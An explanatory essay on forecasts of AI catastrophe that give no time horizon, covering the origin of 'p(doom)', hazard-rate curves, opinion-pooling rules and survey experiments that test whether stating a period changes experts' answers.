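# Forecasts of AI catastrophe that give no date, and why they cannot be pooled with dated ones

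## What does a forecast of AI catastrophe mean when it has no date?

A forecast of AI catastrophe gives the probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or do humanity some other harm on that scale. Company heads, researchers and panels of forecasters have published many such forecasts since 2023. Some specify a period, such as "by 2050" or "within the next ten years". Many are undated, meaning that they specify no period in which the catastrophe would happen. Anyone combining the published forecasts into a single probability of catastrophe by 2050 has to decide what to do with the undated ones.

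Suppose an interviewer asks an expert how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the expert answers only "20 percent." *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, points out that such a number is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief rather than a count of how often this sort of thing has happened before. But the answer lacks a horizon, the period that a forecast covers. The expert might mean a 20 percent chance by 2035 or a 20 percent chance spread over the next thousand years, which are very different beliefs.

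### Where the shorthand came from

People who follow the subject call a number like this a P(doom), for "probability of doom". The earliest known use is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. The commenter, a sceptical programmer named Tim Tyler, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He was referring to prophecies of the end of the world in general, not to AI. One of his examples was a probability of 0.5 from the astronomer Martin Rees. Tyler didn't say what event it referred to or by when, though the title of Rees's book, *Our Final Century*, supplies the period. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, with later popularising the term.

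The term "P(doom)" remained insiders' slang until 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March of that year, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In July the philosopher Nir Eisikovits described months of "P(doom)" predictions from executives and safety researchers in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023). In December Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) presented it as a morbid question circulating in tech.

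The wave of September 2026 was far bigger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned with a post on X that accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and wrote of the probability of human extinction, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024. He attributes the difference mostly to timing, because the public had already turned against data centres, and hearing a claim everywhere is enough to make it seem plausible, whether or not it is true. The economist Tim Harford, who called P(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in the Financial Times that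 month, wondered whether the cause was the recent AI-powered hack of the company Hugging Face.

The coverage then set Hubinger's number beside older ones that covered no stated period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at up to 20, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25 (for things going "really, really badly"). Hubinger may well be the most alarmed of the four, since his figure covers ten years and excludes the risk in later years, but a reader who compares the numbers directly will think he is the least alarmed.

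### The curve behind a dated forecast

A forecast with a date gives one point on a curve F(t), the cumulative probability that the catastrophe has happened by time t. The curve never falls as t grows, because a catastrophe that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100. In the very long run, it approaches the eventual probability, F(∞), which is the probability that the catastrophe ever happens.

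One such curve, with invented numbers, starts at zero at the end of 2026, reaches 2 percent by the end of 2030, 8 percent by the end of 2050 and 15 percent by the end of 2100, then flattens out towards 20 percent. Harford reports real figures from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. The systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. These figures cover one event at two dates, as a curve requires, but because they are upper limits, they don't show how steeply the curve climbs between those dates.

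The slope of F is not quite the danger of a given year, because humanity faces the danger of 2080 only if it gets to 2080. The hazard rate corrects for this. It is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet: the slope of F at time t divided by 1 − F(t), the probability of having come through so far. Add up the hazard from the start to time t and call the total H(t), the accumulated hazard. The probability of coming through is then exp(−H(t)), and so

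F(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)).

Run backwards, the formula gives H(t) = −ln(1 − F(t)), and from that the hazard rates behind the invented curve:

| By the end of | F(t) | Accumulated hazard H(t) | Average hazard rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.5% a year (from the end of 2026) |
| 2050 | 8% | 0.083 | 0.3% a year |
| 2100 | 15% | 0.163 | 0.16% a year |
| ever | 20% | 0.223 | dies away towards zero |

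An eventual probability below 100 percent requires the hazard to add up to a finite total over all future time, which is 0.223 in the bottom row. If the hazard stayed at even 0.16 percent a year after 2100, the cumulative probability would pass 20 percent before 2140 and keep rising towards 100 percent. So a forecast of "20 percent, ever", unlike one of "20 percent by 2100", implies that the danger eventually ends, perhaps because people learn to build powerful AI safely or give up building it.

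### Kinds of horizon

The most robust horizons end on a calendar date, such as 2030 and 2050 in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. The date doesn't change when people repeat the forecast, although "by 2030" can mean by the first day of that year or the last.

Other horizons run from the day of the statement, so the end date depends on that day as well as on the number of years. A survey of 272 experts shows how easily the end date can shift. The University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers ran the survey with the research group MIT FutureTech, announced in June that the experts saw at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes "over the next 5 years". A reader in June would take that to mean by mid-2031, but a chart of the results in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, covers 2025 to 2030. The end date of Hubinger's forecast shifted further. Shendruk (2026),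 in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in September 2036. On the invented curve, moving the end back to 2030 cuts the probability from nearly 4 percent to 2. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives the decade in its opening sentence but not in its headline, so anyone who read only the headline saw an undated forecast.

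A forecast's horizon can also start from an event. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a probability of about 50 percent that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The period has a definite length, but nobody can know its end date until powerful AI exists.

Some forecasts of AI catastrophe give no time horizon. The campaign group PauseAI, which keeps a public list of named people's estimates, warns there that "the time horizon is often not specified". Scribner explains p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a scholarly survey, defines it as a subjective probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes for humanity". Neither definition includes a time period, so an expert who replies "20 percent" has answered the question in full.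 The arguments behind the number often don't include one either. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith builds a case for catastrophe from a chain of premises and notes that the main arguments do not depend on the relevant systems arriving in any particular period. A person convinced by such an argument can therefore arrive at a probability without a date.

People still use estimates that come with no time period. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner tabulate scenarios of existential risk alongside estimates from PauseAI's list, and the table has no column for the time period.

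### What the 20 percent may be

Isaac King's LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024) lists what people might mean by P(doom): that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, shortly after superintelligence arrives, or "like 10 other things". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence goes well beyond them. King complains that people who disagree about a P(doom) may be disagreeing about separate questions, such as whether language models can lead to AGI at all, or whether anyone can make a superintelligence safe. The expert who says "20 percent" could mean one of three things.

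She may mean an eventual probability. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses P(doom) this way, for the chance that AI kills humanity at any point in the indefinite future. The 20 percent is then F(∞), the ceiling of the invented curve, and every dated probability she holds is at or below it. How far below depends on the shape of her curve, which she has not given. On the invented curve, the probability by 2050 is 8 percent, but an expert who thinks all the danger lies in the next fifteen years could also say "20 percent, ever" and put the probability by 2050 at nearly 20 percent.

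She may instead be assuming a customary period that she did not think to mention, most likely this century or the lifetime of people now alive. The mathematician Timothy Gowers seems to assume a lifetime in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he defines his "probability of x-risk" as the probability of extinction by AI, with no period. He estimates that cutting it by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is a thousandth of the people alive today, so the calculation makes most sense if the catastrophe comes while most of them are still alive. He also worries about looking his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face. (He does give a period in a sharper example, a 30 percent chance within five years, which he says is not an extreme position in some circles.) Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticize the whole practice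 of making such forecasts, also include a period in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, where their example of an estimate that would matter to governments is "10% over a few decades".

If the expert's 20 percent covers this century, it is F(2100), and her curve must be higher than the invented one, which reaches only 15 percent by then. With the same shape, hers would level off at about 26 percent. The same beliefs can also produce different percentages. A forty-year-old who held exactly the beliefs in the table would answer about 11 percent for her own lifetime (taking it to end around 2070), 15 percent for the century and 20 percent with no time limit.

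The remaining possibility is that the forecast is conditional, meaning that it assumes something else happens first. "20 percent" would then mean "20 percent if somebody builds AGI". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a large survey in which respondents had to assume, for some questions, that high-level machine intelligence, a machine able to outperform a human on every possible task, will eventually exist. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions, objecting that not every AI researcher takes this for granted.

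To place a conditional forecast on the curve, one has to multiply it by the chance that the condition comes true. Suppose an expert gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and nothing short of AGI can cause the catastrophe. If she gives AGI an 80 percent chance of ever arriving, her eventual probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 20, or 16 percent. To get her probability for a particular year, she needs the chance of AGI by that year. Suppose also that the catastrophe follows AGI at once or not at all. Then two experts who agree on the conditional 20 percent can still give different probabilities of catastrophe by 2050. If one gives AGI a 50 percent chance by then and the other gives it 10 percent, their probabilities of catastrophe are 10 percent and 2 percent.

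The expert may also have had none of these readings in mind. Scribner quotes Hinton, who had just given his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent, telling CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess" from "gut feeling". A gut feeling need not include any view of how the probability is spread over time. If it doesn't, there is no hidden horizon to recover, and anyone who picks one of the readings is supplying a meaning the expert did not intend.

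Forecasts with no date often have two other gaps, which are separate problems. One is an undefined catastrophe. "Doom" covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, and these can have very different probabilities even over the same period. A commenter under King's post imagines Alice, who says 90 percent and means loss of control, and Bob, who says 5 percent and means extinction. Bob thinks loss of control is 95 percent likely, so the two nearly agree without noticing. The other gap is an unstated condition, such as that companies carry on as they do now. Scribner's chart of the expert survey does include one ("under the current business path"), while Hubinger gives a clear event and period but doesn't say what he assumes companies and governments will do in the meantime. Adding "by 2050" to the expert's 20 percent would still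 leave the catastrophe undefined and the condition unstated. An expert who silently assumes that AGI will arrive leaves out both a condition and a date, because the period her forecast covers starts only when AGI exists.

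## Why can an undated probability not be averaged with dated ones?

Anyone who combines forecasts to estimate the probability of catastrophe by 2050 will find some with dates and some without. The expert's undated "20 percent" is easy to average with the rest, but the result is no longer a probability of catastrophe by 2050, and usually not of any other event either. Every rule for combining probabilities assumes that they are all probabilities of the same event.

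### The pooling rules

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. Genest and Zidek's survey, *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), describes the task as aggregating expert opinions about "a quantity of interest", in the singular. In the running example from the introduction to Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024), three epidemiologists also estimate the probability of the same event, that polio will be eradicated by 2030, and give 20, 60 and 70 percent.

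The simplest rule is the linear pool, which is the ordinary mean:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The simple average of the epidemiologists' forecasts is 50 percent. A weighted average gives better forecasters more influence, with weights that add up to 1. The median is the middle value, here 60 percent, and does not depend on how far away the other values are.

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so o = p / (1 − p). One multiplies the n odds together, takes the n-th root and turns the result back into a probability:

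o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = o / (1 + o)

The epidemiologists' odds are 0.25, 1.5 and 2.33. Their product is 0.875, and the cube root of that gives pooled odds of 0.956, or a probability of 49 percent.

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds hardly matters for middling probabilities, but it matters a lot for small ones, and forecasters disagree about which to use. The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give a proposition X probabilities of 10 percent and 1 percent. The mean is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 percent. If the more sceptical expert went down to 1 in 10,000, the mean would fall only to 5.0 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would give 0.33 percent. Supporters of the geometric mean of odds consider that sensitivity a virtue. They also like that if everyone agrees some discovery triples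 the odds of X, the pooled odds triple too, which is not generally true of the mean.

None of this helps with an undated forecast, because both sides of the argument are talking about two probabilities for one X. Elkin and Pettigrew make the assumption explicit. For nearly all of their book, every member of the group assigns probabilities to the same set of propositions, which they call an agenda. They then list conditions that one might want a pooling rule to meet, and three of them matter here:

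- Unanimity preservation: if everyone gives X the same probability, the pool gives X that probability too.
- Boundedness: the pooled probability of X lies between the lowest and the highest probability that anyone gives X.
- Eventwise independence: the pooled probability of X depends only on the members' probabilities for X, and not on their views about anything else.

A theorem from the early 1980s shows that, when there are at least three possible states of the world, only a linear pool, weighted or not, satisfies both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence. But it satisfies them only if all the probabilities being averaged are for the same event, X. "Catastrophe by 2050" and "catastrophe ever" are different propositions, so averaging a probability of one with a probability of the other violates eventwise independence.

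### Five forecasters who agree

Suppose five forecasters all believe the invented curve: 8 percent by the end of 2050, 15 percent by the end of 2100 and 20 percent ever. An interviewer asks each how likely an AI catastrophe is. Three assume the question means by the end of 2050 and answer "8 percent". The other two assume it has no time limit and answer "20 percent". The interviewer records the five answers without dates and pools them. The table shows the result, and what it would have been if one of the three had assumed no time limit.

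| Rule | Three answer for 2050, two for all time | Two answer for 2050, three for all time | What all five believe about 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.8% | 15.2% | 8% |
| Median | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.7% | 14.1% | 8% |

None of the five forecasters believes that the probability by 2050 is 12.8 percent. Their shared curve reaches 12.8 percent in about 2084, if the hazard is constant between 2050 and 2100, but nobody asked about that year. When one forecaster switches to answering for all time, the mean rises to 15.2 percent even though nobody's beliefs have changed, and the curve reaches that level only after 2100.

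Using the geometric mean of odds doesn't solve this problem. The answers correspond to odds of 0.087 and 0.25, and the fifth root of 0.087³ × 0.25² is 0.133, which converts to a probability of 11.7 percent. That is closer to 8 percent than the arithmetic mean is, but only because this method gives lower results than the arithmetic mean for unequal small probabilities. The method also loses its advantage with new evidence. If the five learn that AGI is decades further off than they had thought, their odds of a catastrophe by 2050 fall sharply while their odds of a catastrophe ever may not change, so there is no common factor by which to adjust the pooled odds.

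The median is correct in the first column because most of the forecasters happened to answer the right question. With one more answer to the wrong question, it jumps from 8 to 20, so it is the best of the three rules in the first column and the worst in the second.

The spread is just as misleading, because it suggests a disagreement that doesn't exist. The answers differ by a factor of 2.5, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, and a reader would look for reasons for the difference, perhaps that two of the forecasters work on AI safety. Forecasters can also seem to agree when they don't. If two people both say "20 percent" but one means by 2050 and the other means ever, the second may put the probability by 2050 at 8 percent or at 1 percent.

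A short formula gives the size of the error in the mean. Let T be the horizon of the aggregate and s the share of people who report an eventual probability instead. If everyone holds the same curve,

mean = F(T) + s × (F(∞) − F(T)).

The bracket is the probability that the catastrophe happens after T, which is 12 percent here. Two forecasters in five make s = 0.4, so the error is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points. The number of forecasters doesn't appear in the formula, so five thousand people with the same beliefs and the same mix of answers would produce the same 12.8 percent, only with a much narrower margin of error. Ordinary mistakes in individual forecasts partly cancel out in a large group because some people guess too high and others too low, but this error is always upward.

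Real forecasters also hold different curves, so nobody can work out the size of the error from the data. If the dated forecasts average 8 percent and the undated ones 20 percent, the people who gave no date may be more pessimistic, may be answering a broader question, or both. Some undated forecasts are also conditional on AGI, so they may be higher than even the forecaster's own probability that a catastrophe ever happens.

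Pooling theorists allow a group's probability to fall outside the range of its members' probabilities, which breaks boundedness, when the members' opinions are evidence for one another. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97 percent confident of the right dose of a drug and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 percent confident of the same dose. The doctor should arguably become more than 97 percent confident, because the colleague's opinion is further evidence about the same dose for the same patient. This doesn't justify a group probability of 12.8 percent for 2050, because the five forecasters have no such evidence to give each other. All five believe the probability for 2050 is 8 percent, and the two who said "20 percent" would have said so if the interviewer had asked.

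### Pooling whole curves

The five answers would have caused no trouble if each forecaster had handed over the whole curve. Statisticians often pool forecasts in this form. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) takes cumulative distribution functions as its inputs, each of which gives the probability that a quantity falls at or below every possible value, and describes the linear pool as the prevalent way to combine them. For catastrophe curves this means averaging date by date:

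F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n, for each t.

An ordinary cumulative distribution function rises to 100 percent, but a catastrophe curve can level off at 20 percent because the remaining 80 percent is the probability that no catastrophe ever happens. The formula averages the forecasters' values separately at each date, so five identical curves that reach 8 percent by 2050 and eventually 20 percent average to the same curve. A forecaster who says only "20 percent, ever" gives the final value of a curve but no value for 2050, so her forecast can't be included in the average for that year.

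A small literature deals with groups whose members have opinions about different things. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two climate scientists, Xia and Yoaav, who estimate how far the sea will rise in the next ten years. Both give a probability for a rise of between 1 and 2 centimetres (0.3 and 0.5), but only Xia gives one for a smaller rise and only Yoaav gives one for a larger rise. The easy option is to pool only the probabilities for the middle range, which gives 0.4. Elkin and Pettigrew find this unsatisfactory because it gives the pair a joint opinion about only one of the three ranges. Leaving undated forecasts out of a 2050 aggregate is the same procedure, but the objection, though fair for sea levels, has less force for someone who only wanted the figure for 2050.

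They report that the most promising method is one proposed by Pettigrew. It first fills in each person's missing probabilities as evenly as that person's stated ones allow (by maximising entropy), and then pools the completed sets. For the five forecasters, the possible outcomes are "catastrophe by 2050", "catastrophe after 2050" and "never". For the three who said 8 percent by 2050, the method splits the remaining 92 percent equally between the other two outcomes. For the two who said 20 percent ever, it assigns 10 percent by 2050 and 10 percent after. The linear pool of these completed forecasts puts the probability by 2050 at 8.8 percent, which seems very good because it is close to the stated 8 percent. But it also puts the eventual probability at 40.4 percent, when all five believe it is 20, because the method assigned the three dated forecasters an eventual probability of 54 percent.

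Even the 8.8 percent figure is arbitrary, because it depends on how many periods the future is divided into. The method spreads undated probability evenly across those periods, which is reasonable only as long as nobody knows anything about how it should be distributed. If a sixth person added a forecast for 2100, the method would have to split "after 2050" into two periods. It would then spread the undated 20 percent over three periods instead of two, so only 6.7 percent would fall before 2050, and the original five forecasts would pool to 7.5 percent.

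### What an eventual 20 percent implies

An undated forecast does carry some information about 2050, if the expert really means an eventual probability. Since the curve never falls,

F(T) ≤ F(∞) for every date T.

The probability of a catastrophe by 2050 cannot exceed the probability that one ever happens, so undated forecasts can put an upper bound on a pooled figure for 2050. But an expert who says "20 percent, ever" could still give anything from 0 to 20 percent for 2050. Similarly, someone who says "8 percent by 2050" must put the eventual probability at 8 percent or more, but could choose any figure from 8 to 100 percent.

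The undated forecast's other implications concern the far future. An eventual probability of 20 percent means that the hazard accumulated over all time is only −ln 0.8 = 0.223, as on the invented curve. A constant hazard eventually exceeds any such total. At 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative probability passes 20 percent after 223 years, 50 percent after 693 and 95 percent after about 3,000.

Even if the hazard rate keeps falling, the cumulative probability can still approach 100 percent. Take a hazard rate of 0.1 / (10 + t), where t is the number of years from now. It starts at 1 percent a year, halves after ten years and is down to 0.1 percent after ninety. The accumulated hazard is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), which grows very slowly but without limit, so the cumulative probability passes 20 percent after about 83 years and 50 percent after about 10,000, and tends to 100. A hazard rate that halves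 at regular intervals adds up to a finite total. Starting from 1 percent a year, it would have to halve about every fifteen and a half years for that total to be 0.223, which corresponds to a cumulative probability of 20 percent.

There is another way to stay at 20 percent, which is for something else to end the exposure, whether a lasting solution to AI safety or humanity's extinction from an unrelated cause. Suppose that, as long as humanity is exposed, the catastrophe comes at a constant rate h and the exposure ends at a constant rate c. Whichever comes first settles the matter, so the eventual probability of catastrophe is h / (h + c), and the curve is

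F(t) = h / (h + c) × (1 − exp(−(h + c) × t)).

This gives 20 percent whenever c is four times h. In this model, the hazard rate stays constant for as long as humanity is exposed. The overall hazard rate still falls toward zero, because the exposure has already ended in a growing share of the possible futures it averages over.

The eventual probability depends only on the ratio of h to c, not on how fast the two rates are. The next table measures time from the end of 2026.

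| Catastrophe rate h, while exposed | Rate c at which exposure ends | F(2050) | F(2100) | F(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 20% a year | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 0.5% a year | 2% a year | 9.0% | 16.9% | 20% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.4% a year | 2.3% | 6.2% | 20% |

Three experts with these beliefs would all say "20 percent" if nobody asked for a date. The expert in the top row expects the danger to be over within a couple of decades. The expert in the bottom row thinks most of the danger lies beyond 2100, and her probability for 2050 is about a ninth of the top-row expert's. Neither could have arrived at 20 percent without a view on how and when the danger ends. A forecaster who gives a figure for 2050 needs no such view, because she can have a well-formed opinion about the next twenty-four years without having one about the twenty-second century.

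### The single-transition defence

The best defence of pooling undated forecasts is that the far future matters little. On this view, people will at some point build systems more capable than themselves, and if humanity gets through that transition, the danger is over, whereas someone living beside a volcano remains at risk. An expert who says "20 percent" is giving the chance that the transition goes badly, and a date would add little.

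The idea goes back to the distinction between state risks and step risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced. The encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and the total risk generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

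Suppose that this is right, and write q for the chance that the transition ends in catastrophe and G(T) for the chance that it has taken place by date T. If the outcome is settled at once and q doesn't depend on when the transition comes, then

F(T) = q × G(T) and F(∞) = q × G(∞).

Dividing one by the other gives F(T) / F(∞) = G(T) / G(∞). The share of the eventual probability that falls before the horizon equals the share of the transition's probability that falls before it. A step risk doesn't depend on how long the transition takes, but the chance of having suffered it by 2050 depends heavily on whether the transition has started by then.

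The five forecasters could believe in a single transition. Their curve follows from q = 20 percent and a transition that is certain to come eventually, with a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 40 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. They would then accept everything in the defence, but the mean of their answers would still be 12.8 percent when it should be 8 percent.

The defence depends on an early transition. If the five put a 95 percent chance on the transition by 2050, their probability of catastrophe by then would be 19 percent. Three answers of 19 and two of 20 average 19.4, and an error of 0.4 of a percentage point is too small to matter. With two undated answers in five and an eventual probability of 20 percent, the error stays within one point as long as at least seven eighths of that probability falls before the horizon. An expert who is nearly sure that superintelligence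 will arrive in the next fifteen years, and that its arrival will decide the outcome, can use "20 percent" and "20 percent by 2050" almost interchangeably.

So the defence works for some experts and some horizons. The same undated forecast may be good enough for an aggregate for 2200 but bad for one for 2030. The defence works best for people who expect AGI soon, and fails for someone who thinks that today's methods will never lead to AGI but that AGI will be very hard to control whenever it comes. If she gives a probability of 20 percent, almost none of it may fall before 2050. Someone who expects AGI soon could also say 20 percent, and the person compiling the aggregate would see no difference. To find out which forecast the defence covers, he would have to ask both experts when they expect the transition, and then he could just as well ask for the probability by 2050.

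The premise of a single transition is also open to doubt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which sets out a research agenda for the organisation Forethought, argues that rapid progress in AI would confront people with many challenges besides AI takeover and engineered pandemics. Three separate dangers, each with about a 7 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, would give a combined chance of about 20 percent. Their dates would matter, because an aggregate for 2050 should include only the dangers that come before 2050. But the paper also partly supports the defence, because it expects perhaps a century's worth of technological progress within a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Several dangers within one decade can be treated much like a single transition, provided that the decade falls before the forecast's end date.

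Surviving a transition may not end the danger either. Humanity survived the invention of nuclear weapons, for example, but still lives with the danger they pose. Suppose people came safely through the arrival of superintelligence in 2040 but then faced a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year from its misuse. That would add about 4 points to a 20 percent forecast by 2090, and the eventual probability would be 100 percent unless the hazard faded or something else ended it. An expert who expects such a hazard to be permanent can't mean that the probability of catastrophe ever happening is 20 percent, so she probably has some period in mind.

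Finally, q may depend on the date. A later transition might leave more time for safety research, or more time for a reckless competitor to catch up. *State vs. step risk* takes no general position on whether postponing a step risk is good, because that varies from one risk to another. Suppose an expert thinks the transition is as likely to come before 2050 as after, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if it comes before and 10 percent if it comes after. Her probability of eventual catastrophe is 20 percent, and her probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 15 percent. If she thought the chance was 20 percent whenever the transition came, the eventual probability would still be 20 percent, but the probability by 2050 would be 10 percent. If she expected delay to make things worse, with a 10 percent chance before 2050 and 30 percent after, the eventual probability would again be 20 percent,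 but the probability by 2050 would be 5 percent.

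## Does stating a date change the number people give?

The five forecasters who shared one curve answered 8 or 20 percent depending on the time period they assumed. Real experts may be less consistent. If they give about the same percentage whether or not the question has a date, someone compiling an aggregate could argue that a missing date makes no practical difference, whatever the pooling rules require. The best test is to randomly assign experts to answer the same question with or without a stated time period.

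### A hundred years or no limit

The research group AI Impacts tested whether stating a period changes the answer in its autumn 2023 survey, which 2,778 AI researchers answered (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). At the end of the questionnaire, each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about catastrophe. The first asked how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave no period. The second added the words "within the next 100 years". The third also gave no period, but it specified humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause.

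| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No period | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |
| No period, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points |

Only the top two rows test the effect of stating a date, because their wording is otherwise identical. Random assignment, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, means the groups differ only by chance. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so the answers may be higher or lower than those of the field as a whole. But any such bias should affect both versions about equally, so it should not change the difference between them much.

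The difference is small. Both medians are 5 percent, and the means are 1.8 points apart, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. A 95 percent interval for the true gap runs from slightly below zero to 3.9 points, so the date could make no difference, or nearly a quarter of the average undated probability could belong to the time after 2123. The identical medians don't narrow this down much, since the median would stay at 5 percent even if many of the people above it cut their answers from 20 to 10 percent.

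The version that names a cause helps show how precisely these numbers should be read. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment (deliberate misuse is another), so a consistent person can't find it more probable than all the ways together. Yet the mean for this version is 3.2 points higher than for the general one, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, and the median is twice as high. The 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, found a gap in the same direction, 20.5 percent with a named cause against 15.7 percent without. Naming a cause raised the numbers by more than the hundred-year limit lowered them, probably by making the catastrophe easier to picture.

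Respondents also answered a broader question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that outperforms people at every task. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity. On average, they gave 9 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. This question sets no end date, assumes that HLMI arrives and covers at least as wide a range of outcomes. These differences should all push the answer above 16.2 percent, but it was 7 points lower. Making people divide a fixed total among good and bad outcomes seems to have affected their answers far more than any difference in what the questions meant.

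Grace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, citing a related study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart to differently worded questions about existential risk from AI. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and Grace and colleagues think their training might reduce the effect. Still, the format alone can move the mean in this survey by 7 points, so a gap of 1.8 points is a poor measure of how much danger respondents expect after 2123.

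AI Impacts uses the hundred-year version to argue that if the chance is 5 percent within 100 years, it is presumably at least 5 percent for all time. That is correct, since F(T) ≤ F(∞), but it gives no estimate of the risk by 2050. AI Impacts also treats the similar answers to the different versions as evidence that the result is robust. This is fair when the claim is that AI researchers in general take the risk seriously. But similar answers are reassuring only if the change in wording should not matter. Anyone who sees much danger after 2123 should give a lower number for the next 100 years than for all time, so the lack of a clear difference needs an explanation.

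### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, about a tenth of those invited, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the undated question rose from 5 percent to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The mean across all three versions, with 1,489 respondents, was 18.2 percent.

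The combined mean for 2024 cannot show whether the hundred-year limit had an effect, because it also includes the version about losing control of AI, which drew the highest answers in 2023. In that year the means were 14.4 percent for the hundred-year version, 16.2 for the undated version and 19.4 for the version about control. Combining them in the same way gives 16.6 percent, only 0.4 points above the undated mean, because the high and low versions nearly cancelled out. The same could have happened in 2024. If half the respondents again saw the undated version and a quarter saw each of the others, those two must have averaged about 18 percent. Both could have been at 18, or the hundred-year version could have been at 15 and the version about control at 21.

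The combined figure also illustrates the problem with pooling, since it averages answers about the next hundred years with answers about no particular period and gives the probability of neither. In the press, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* omits the period altogether. It reports a mean of 18 percent and a median of 10 from 1,489 people as the answer to a single question about extinction or lasting disempowerment, so a reader can't tell that some of them were asked about the next hundred years.

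Pooling the answers distorts the result only slightly here, because a century is a long time and researchers disagree by much more than the limit could plausibly change their answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so the probability at the upper quartile is 25 times that at the lower. Pooling could have distorted the result much more if one version of the question had said "by 2030".

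### How the undated question spread

Others have mostly reused the undated version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for the audience of an event at Harvard University, adding a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, and also to the added parenthesis, the answer format and two years of AI progress between the surveys. Different time horizons could also contribute. When a question gives no date, people who expect AGI within a few years may have a quite different period in mind from people who expect it within a few generations.

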